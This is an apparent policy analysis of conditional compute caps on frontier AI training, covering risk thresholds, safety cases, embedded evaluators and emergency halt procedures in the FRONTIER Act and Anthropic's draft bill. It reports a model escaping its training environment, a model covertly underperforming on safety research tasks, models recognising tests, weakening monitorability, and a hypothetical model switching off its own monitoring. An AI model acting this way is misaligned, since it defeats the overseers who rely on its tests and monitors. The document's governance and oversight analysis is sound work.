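As an hourly rate, 1% a month is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure is the permanent loss of human control, possibly with extinction, rather than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project admits that its threshold is "enormously high" but proposes it because it thinks the alternative is worse. In its example, companies racing at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything would run a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation in the United States alone might reduce that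 to about 40% without letting China get ahead. Split among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% a month each. The threshold is therefore based on what the group thinks one country could achieve, rather than on a level of risk anyone should be content with. The group would tighten it if China regulated too, and relax it if China sped up.

Even 1% might be very hard to reach, because the systems would be changing so quickly. A company would need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if it caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Assessors would also need good reason to believe the company would follow those plans under pressure.

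A monthly limit on each company's risk does not limit the total risk. If three companies each run a 1% risk a month, the total reaches 66% in three years. With six companies, it reaches 64% in 17 months. A company that slowed down but ran the same monthly risk for twice as long would increase the total risk while obeying the limit. A better rule would set a risk budget for the whole period and divide it among the companies. To keep the total for three companies to 1% over 17 months, each company's risk could be only about 1 in 5,000 a month. These figures assume that the companies' risks are independent. If the companies use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total will be lower.

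Whatever the figure, developers can rarely show from experience alone that they have met it. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in a given number of trials, a developer needs about three times that many trials without a failure. For one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials.

| Limit | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| One in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
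| One in 10 million a year | 30 million years |
| 0.1% per period of use | 3,000 such periods |
| 1% per company per month | 300 company-months, or more than eight years for three companies |

Aircraft makers can test each system separately and calculate how often they will all fail together. If an aircraft needs only one of three independent systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known and independent failure rates, so a probability for an AI catastrophe is largely an expert's judgement. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to produce a very broad range rather than a clear threshold.

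The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. But if one assessor says 0.01% and another says 10%, the plain average is about 5%, and the company fails. If an assessor who says 1% replaces the second one, the average falls to about 0.5%, and the company passes without having changed anything.

### Weighing benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" test weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. It has an advantage over a limit on probability alone because it counts what the public loses when a regulator refuses a useful model. But it sets no maximum risk, so a company may impose more risk if it promises more benefits. The company also knows far more than any official about what its model might do, and it has an incentive to be optimistic.

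The bill does not specify what the benefits should be compared with. Suppose a developer's new model would save 10,000 lives, but the developer's existing model could save 9,000 of them if hospitals made full use of it. Only the other 1,000 should count in favour of taking an extra risk, but under the bill's wording the developer could claim all 10,000.

On the other side of the balance, a catastrophic risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material" and arises in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Help that the public can already find elsewhere does not count. These criteria are sensible, but they exclude dangers nobody foresaw, which are a large part of the argument for a cap.

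The test also applies to a model that a developer makes available or uses. To use it for permission to train, a drafter would have to extend it to a model that does not exist yet, whose benefits and risks would both be guesses. Buhl and colleagues describe a better way to weigh benefits against risks, which other industries use. These industries set one level of risk that nobody may exceed and a much lower one below which no further work is needed. Between the two, a company must take every reasonable precaution. Benefits and costs matter only in that range, so a promise of great benefits cannot justify an intolerable risk.

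### Naming the outcomes

A drafter can also list outcomes that must not happen. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduced them. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a developer had breached a threshold. Raman and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, advise setting each threshold some way short of the intolerable outcome, to leave a margin of safety. They would measure an increase in risk against a base case, such as what people can already do without the model. They argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now rather than waiting for exact ones.

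Their own long list runs from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. A permit for one training run is poorly suited to the slower harms, which depend on how millions of people use many models, and other laws can deal with them better. Naming outcomes works well for sudden harms because an inspector can often observe whether they have happened, such as whether someone has copied the model's parameters out of the building. But a list of outcomes doesn't specify how likely each one is, and no developer can promise that one will never happen.

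The most workable standard for a permit to exceed a cap is probably a short list of observable outcomes, with margins set by an overall risk budget. The budget would rest on judgement, but officials would not have to argue over whether the risk of each application was 0.9% or 1.1%.

### The safety case

Once the standard is set, the usual proposal is that the developer prove compliance with a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the defence, rail and offshore oil industries later adopted it. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues reduce it to a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The case also has to state the setting it covers, because a model that is safe on a sealed server may not be safe on the open internet.

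A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument. If a developer reports only that its model failed 200 hacking tasks, a reader still has to work out whether those tasks resemble real attacks, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether next month's update will change the result. In a safety case, the developer has to answer such questions in writing, so a reviewer can find and challenge the weakest step in the argument.

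Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer, a point the Conditional AI Safety Treaty left unclear. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways already work this way, and approve a safety case before they license anyone to build or operate.

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI, where detailed rules would soon be out of date and the few companies involved can afford the work. They acknowledge that reviewers have to use their judgement, which allows favouritism, and that outsiders may struggle to check a long and partly secret document. They also note little empirical evidence that safety cases make anything safer, although most people who work with them believe they do.

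A bad safety case can do harm by lending authority to a decision the company has already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, fear that AI companies are heading for it. Most published work on AI safety cases starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where the argument for safety rests on how engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of design, and tests are only one part of it. They want a case to begin before development, continue until the developer retires the system, and cover early decisions such as what to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning people cannot follow.

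Their criticism matters even more for a compute cap than for a release decision, because the developer needs permission before training and so can offer only an early case.

Clymer and colleagues also propose that reviewers read a "risk case", a rival document arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who devised risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. For frontier AI, the idea still seems worth the modest expense, because a company that has already bought the chips has a strong motive to leave out awkward evidence, and somebody should be paid to look for it.

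### What the argument can rest on

A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and Clymer and colleagues set out the steps for doing so. A red team lists the ways a user or the model itself could cause one, then designs tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be able to do. Testers train the model further on these tasks to bring out any ability it has. If it still fails, and the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be, the model probably cannot cause the catastrophe. Matching the attackers' inventiveness is the hardest condition to meet, because they will have longer to think and may have better tools.

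If the model does have a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards stop anyone from using it. These might include filters on requests, monitoring, or keeping the model off the internet. To test them, the red team assumes the worst about the model and its users and tries to beat the safeguards. The argument can still hold as the model becomes more capable, but only while the red team can think of everything the model could think of. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), such claims become hard to justify once a system's capabilities are comparable to those of human experts.

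The developer's remaining option is to argue that the model could do the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this, since the model may face situations after release that no tester tried, or may behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling this out will take fundamental advances in research. They add that people may eventually have to rely on trusted AI advisers to judge other AI systems, but someone would then have to show that the advisers can be trusted.

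One paper rated 16 arguments for an AI system's safety on whether developers could use them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

Companies have already had to move beyond the easiest argument, that their models aren't capable enough to be dangerous. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for risks such as irreversible loss of control, so tests of their abilities were enough. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company planning a larger model of the same kind could not credibly claim that the model would be unable to hack, so it would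 have to rely on safeguards, trust, or both.

Researchers have drafted parts of such cases. AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks (December 2024) and an example case for safeguards against misuse (June 2025). These sketches show a developer what to write, but the developer would still have to find the evidence.

### A case for ten times the limit

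Suppose a law caps training at 10^26 operations and a company wants to use 10^27. The company has 500,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples, so the run would take 58 days. A much shortened version of the safety case it might write before the model exists follows. All the figures are invented.

1. Claim: the chance that this run leads to any of three outcomes is below one in 10,000. The outcomes are that someone steals the model's parameters, that the model gains access to any system outside the site, or that it acquires an ability on the regulator's danger list without the company noticing.
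2. Setting: the company trains the model at one site with no internet connection, and only named staff and outside testers can use it. The case does not cover release, or use of the model in AI research.
3. Forecast: the company trained smaller models by the same methods with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They completed 1%, 3% and 9% of a secret set of weapons-related tasks. The trend points to 27% at 10^27, with a plausible range of 15% to 50%. The regulator regards 40% as dangerous.
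4. Checkpoints: training stops at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 operations, and again at the end. Outside testers get two weeks at each of the first four stops, and may give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.
5. Security: no employee can copy the parameters alone. An outside team spent three months trying to steal a decoy model from the site and failed.
6. Halting: the company stops the run within 15 minutes if a score exceeds 30%, if the model tries to reach an outside system, or if monitoring or security fails. The head of safety can order this without anyone's approval. Training resumes only after the regulator accepts a revised case.

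The forecast cannot justify the run by itself. It extrapolates from three points by a factor of ten, the upper end of its range (50%) is above the danger level, and skills can appear abruptly. The forecast is useful mainly because it commits the company to a prediction. If the model scores 20% at the first checkpoint, when the smaller model of that size scored 9%, the company has misunderstood something and should stop, even though 20% is not dangerous.

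The checkpoints therefore matter most. The company would reach them after about 6, 12, 23 and 46 days of training, so a new ability could appear unnoticed in the 23 days between the last two. Brief automatic tests every day would narrow that gap. The outside testers also need enough time, because a half-trained model has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so a quick test would underestimate its abilities.

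Four two-week stops add 56 days to the project and nearly double its length. If the chips stood idle, each stop would waste 168 million chip-hours, or $336 million at $2 an hour, although the company could use most of the chips to serve customers. A company will therefore want shorter stops. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they already get far less time than before to study models ahead of release. The law should set a minimum length for each stop.

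An honest reviewer might reject the case on security alone. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile government's hackers, and three months of attempts by a private team are weak evidence of what a state could do in a year. Theft would also defeat the other precautions, since thieves would not keep the company's filters, monitors or stopping rules.

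The halting conditions have a recent precedent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its offline training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. That month it also dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed internal tests of whether it kept to what users had authorised. So a company can halt valuable work when it wants to. But a model can do a lot in two and a half hours, so the sample case sets a time limit and lets one person give the order.

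Feakins and colleagues would still object to a separate case for training, because splitting the process into parts can hide how early decisions cause later problems. A drafter can meet the objection by making this case the first part of a single document, which the developer must extend before it uses or releases the model. Buhl and colleagues' sample case also lapses once the model's abilities have grown beyond a stated buffer, for instance because the developer has added more than 10% to the model's original training. For a run of 10^27 operations, that 10% is 10^26, which equals the entire cap.

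### How far test results can be trusted

The best evidence that a model cannot help with a task comes from watching people attempt the task with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This kind of result is much stronger evidence than a score on written questions, because much of biology depends on manual skill that a model's descriptions cannot supply.

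However, a developer could not use this trial in a safety case for a new model. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial did not measure the effect of stronger ones, which may explain more clearly, spot mistakes in photographs or plan the whole project. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. Even for the models tested, "no significant difference" does not rule out an effect. If 10% of novices would finish the tasks without AI and 20% with it, a trial that divided 153 people evenly would miss that doubling more often than not. A developer also could not complete such a trial within a two-week checkpoint.

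Tests on the model alone are quicker, but they have become harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities work, and that the model generally did not disclose the difference. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI researcher who says there is no evidence that this was strategic. The motive hardly matters for a safety case, because a low score no longer proves that the model lacks the ability.

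Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that this made its tests less informative, according to the newsletter Transformer.

Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

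These problems leave tests useful, but better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it can certainly hack. If it fails, it may be unable to hack, or it may have had the wrong tools or not used its full ability. A regulator can therefore be much more confident in stopping a run because of a bad result than in approving one because of a good result. Extra training on the tested tasks reduces this uncertainty.

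OpenAI says it uses fixed tests, observes models during training and internal use, and sets AI agents to search for misbehaviour. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the company said on 3 December that it wants to know how models will behave in far more situations than it can ever test. Several methods with different weaknesses are better evidence than any one of them, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that can detect when people are watching could weaken all three methods.

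### If nobody can pass

Opponents of conditional limits can therefore argue that a cap with an exception for safe models is in effect a ban if no developer can honestly show that a much larger model would be safe. Statements from the people who know most about safety cases support this objection. Buhl, Hilton and their co-authors wrote in their article for AISI that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Inc. Russia reported that AISI's leaders told the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control.

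Buhl and colleagues had answered the objection in 2024. They agreed that writing an adequate case for advanced systems might require breakthroughs, but argued that this was a reason to hold the systems back rather than drop the requirement. Similarly, a pharmaceutical company may not sell a drug it cannot show is safe, even if safety is difficult to prove.

That reply is right about release but less complete for training, because the developer can still keep the model in a sealed building and delete it if the tests go badly. How much that helps depends on whether the building is in fact sealed, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that companies have been too confident about this. A developer with excellent containment might be able to justify training a model that it could not yet justify releasing, and the law should let it make that case.

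Unlike a ban, a condition also gives companies a commercial reason to pay for better tests, security and alignment research, and the limit loosens without a new vote when that work succeeds. But this happens only if the condition describes evidence that somebody could produce. Requiring a developer to prove that its model can never cause a catastrophe amounts to a ban, and legislators who want a ban should say so. A company can work towards showing that a team with the skills of a foreign intelligence service could not steal the model's parameters in six months, although that standard is very demanding.

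Legislators should also say openly that every early application will probably fail. If they promise the industry that permits will be available within a year, officials will be under pressure to accept the first well-presented document, and the result will be safety that exists only on paper. An agency that expects to refuse early applications can publish what each one lacked, so the next applicant knows which problem to work on.

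Smaller steps would make the standard easier to meet without lowering it. A developer that wants ten times the limit must forecast far beyond any model it has tested. If the law limited each permit to a doubling, the developer could check its forecast against a finished model before applying again, and it would need four permits to reach 10^27. Each permit would also use up part of the overall risk budget, so a developer could not reach that level just by applying repeatedly.

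## Who judges the evidence and who can order a stop

A safety case is useful only if someone reads it, decides whether it is good enough, and stops the work if it isn't. A law can give these jobs to different people. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a private firm would examine the largest developers, a cabinet member could halt a model, and judges would review the halt afterwards. In current laws, bills and company practice, six kinds of people or organizations judge the evidence.

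| Judge | What it can see | Who pays | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | The developer | It profits from a favourable answer |
| A paid auditor | Records and staff that show whether the company kept its own rules | The developer | It passes a company that keeps weak rules |
| A licensed verifier | Unredacted records, systems and staff | The developer | Developers hire the most lenient one |
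| Evaluators inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to show | The developer or the evaluators' own funders | The company narrows the access or ends it |
| An agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or industry fees | Politicians use it to punish a company or to spare one |
| A court | What the two sides bring | Taxpayers | It acts too late, or misunderstands the evidence |

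### Choosing and paying the examiner

The FRONTIER Act would use both auditors and verifiers. An auditor would check every year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. Only very large developers would also need a verifier, which would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were adequate. According to the bill text on Trahan's House website, verifiers would report at least every six months to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before officials saw it. A verifier would have seven days to report anything it learned that overturned an earlier favourable finding.

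Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to make verifiers good at their work, because no developer would want one that was known for being slow or incompetent, or that charged more. But a thorough examination is slow and expensive, so the same competition could reward leniency. If one of five licensed verifiers is lenient, developers who can choose may all hire it, whereas if an agency assigns verifiers at random, each developer has a one in five chance of getting it.

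The bill relies mainly on the threat that a verifier will lose its licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Revocation might come only after an accident. Victims could seldom sue the verifier, because the bill protects verifiers from claims over a catastrophe except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

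Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, suggests two better protections. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay them. Both ideas would fit easily into the FRONTIER Act.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government officials should do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to firms they approve, because a private market for independent checks does not yet exist. Whoever does the checking will depend partly on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they rated the best current practice at the lowest. Only at the highest level, which is not yet technically feasible, could an auditor rule out serious deception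 by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six researchers from the evaluator METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its assessments without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

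METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator in Accenture's position could lose its joint business as well as its fee if it published a damning report.

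OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in the summer, to which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but had escorts and used devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators were not free to disclose anything it removed.

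On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi judges the terms better than the pilot's but well short of employee access. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise.

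Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. Restricting what evaluators can copy and where they can work afterward would address that risk without hiding safety failures.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR, which Anthropic let in voluntarily, can embarrass the company by publishing a critical report but cannot stop a training run.

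The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that misses either date will not have broken any law.

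### How the government stopped two models

The US government has shown it can force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that customers regained access the next day.

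The order took effect quickly, as an emergency requires. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively shut the models down without a public explanation. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defence secretary had designated it a supply-chain risk. This history does not show that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, but without published reasons, outsiders could not judge whether it had.

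The administration also has a voluntary framework for pre-release testing of models. A June executive order called for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI regards this request and the action against Anthropic as de facto licensing, and Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. Under a formal licensing law, a company would at least know what it had to show and where it could appeal.

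### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with a fixed procedure. The procedure would apply when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of catastrophe.

1. Referral: a verifier that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
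2. Provisional order: the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait. The order expires after 45 days at most.
3. Hearing: the company has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
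4. Final order: the Secretary makes a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
5. Lifting the order: each order must state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift it when the company meets them or the imminent risk has passed. A company can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.
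6. Court review: after a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not evade the order by distilling the model into a new one.

The deadlines bind the Secretary too. If a company requests a hearing and the Secretary fails to decide before the 45 days run out, the order expires, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. The Secretary therefore cannot keep a model shut down by delaying the hearing. But the Secretary appoints the hearing officer, and no court can examine the evidence until there is a final order. Before then, a company can challenge only the constitutionality of the law or of the Secretary's authority.

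According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still act on other grounds, such as keeping a strategic technology from foreigners, so the bill might not have prevented the June order.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a halt would require a foreseeable and imminent danger on the scale of a catastrophe under California's law, which means more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological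 weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected critics' reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a halt would do to the developer. Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was surprised that it would not require evaluators to be licensed. He considers licensing the minimum needed to stop them from competing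 to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said Anthropic was still working out how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He compared the court procedure with the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz answered that the workplace law lets a judge order a temporary halt without notifying the employer.

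Anthropic's preference for a judge is not merely self-serving, because it had recent experience of an executive branch that could shut its products down overnight. Bullock also thinks limiting emergency powers may make some sense if one doesn't trust the president. But Cimino said the draft would leave in place export controls, which the government had used in June. The draft would thus restrict a new safety power while leaving the government able to abuse the existing one.

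Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bipartisan bill. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold, partly because the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models.

### One case under both bills

Suppose a very large developer uses a new model to maintain its own software. An outside examiner concludes that the model can break into the control systems of power grids and has twice switched off its own monitoring. The examiner estimates a 5% chance of an attack within a month that costs more than $1 billion. The developer blames faulty software for the monitoring failures and puts the chance of such an attack at 0.1%.

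In the table, the government takes two days to issue its order under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, it takes nine days to prepare its case and the judge takes a week to rule. These intervals and the date of the final order are invented, but the deadlines come from the bills.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verifier finds an imminent risk | Evaluator completes an assessment with the same finding |
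| 3 | Last day to refer it to the Secretary | Last day to report it to the Commerce Department |
| 5 | Secretary issues a provisional order without notice, and the company shuts the model down | Model still running |
| 12 | Model off | Department asks the court for a halt, with the model still running |
| 15 | Last day for the company to request a hearing, which it does | Model still running |
| 19 | Model off | Judge orders a halt or refuses one |
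| 45 | Secretary's deadline to decide after the hearing | |
| 48 | Secretary issues a final order, and the company sues | |
| 50 | Provisional order would have expired | |
| 58 | Court must have set a timetable for the lawsuit | |
| 138 | Final order expires unless the Secretary renews it | |

The extra 14 days of use under Anthropic's draft carry a little over a 2% chance of disaster if the examiner is right. If the company is right, the FRONTIER Act leaves it without the model for at least 43 days before a judge can look at the evidence. A judge could act much faster than in this example, but would still have to understand the case before the model stopped.

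Anthropic's June framework contains a better solution than either bill. It suggests that an agency might impose a provisional remedy at once, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a 14-day limit, the model in the example would stop on day 5, and the government would have to persuade a judge by day 19. A wrongful order would then keep the model offline for two weeks, and an official with a grudge could not extend it without convincing an independent judge.

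Neither bill would help if the examiner expected an attack costing $400 million. The FRONTIER Act also counts only the damage from a single incident, so a model likely to cause 20 attacks costing $100 million each would not qualify, despite the $2 billion total. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft leaves out other harms, such as AI-powered fraud. The FRONTIER Act is stricter about reporting. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so officials could learn about many dangers that they had no power to stop. For smaller risks, a drafter could let the Secretary impose lighter measures, such as disconnecting a model from the internet for a week.

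### Who has to prove what

Under both bills, a company may build and use a model until the government shows that it is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act makes that fairly easy, because the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define. To overturn the final order, the company has to show the court that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge who would have decided differently must still uphold an order that is lawful and reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to convince a judge that the danger is real and imminent and that nothing short of a halt will prevent it.

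A conditional cap puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. In the example, suppose further tests could not settle whether the risk was 5% or 0.1%. The Secretary might still halt the model, but a judge applying Anthropic's draft would probably refuse to, because the government would not have proved its case. Under a conditional cap, the company could not have trained the model without first resolving that doubt.

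The burden of proof also determines whether a company gains from secrecy. If the government must prove that a company is dangerous, the company does better when examiners see less. A company that needs permission has a reason to open its records, because a gap in the evidence means a refusal. The promises of employee access would probably be easier to enforce if a permit depended on them.

A compute law should set different burdens of proof above and below the cap. The developer should have to justify a run above the cap, since it chose to take the extra risk and knows most about it. The government should have to justify a halt below the cap, where most models are harmless. It still needs an emergency power there, because some dangerous models will need less compute than the cap allows.

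### An office created in one line

The FRONTIER Act gives most of the preparatory work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but it establishes the post only in its list of definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill sets no budget for the office and gives it no special authority to match what technical experts can earn elsewhere. The office may charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of running a register. King notes that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing group for testing AI models.

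Critics of the bill doubt that such an office could write all its rules within 180 days. Any delay by the office would also delay the deadline for hiring verifiers, because the largest developers have up to a year to hire a verifier after the office first licenses one with room for a client. Even if the office issued that licence on day 180, these developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one.

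The Secretary's emergency power does not depend on any of this. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one. If the office is too weak to produce those methods, the Secretary could halt a model for 90 days without a technical assessment. Congress could prevent that by funding the office, requiring Senate confirmation of its head, and requiring a technical assessment for every final order.

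## Detecting violations, at home and across borders

A training run of 10^26 operations is hard to hide. In the earlier example, it keeps 50,000 chips busy for 58 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the chips draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. The local electricity company knows about a customer of that size, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment.

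Outsiders already use such clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite images as one check among several in future AI agreements.

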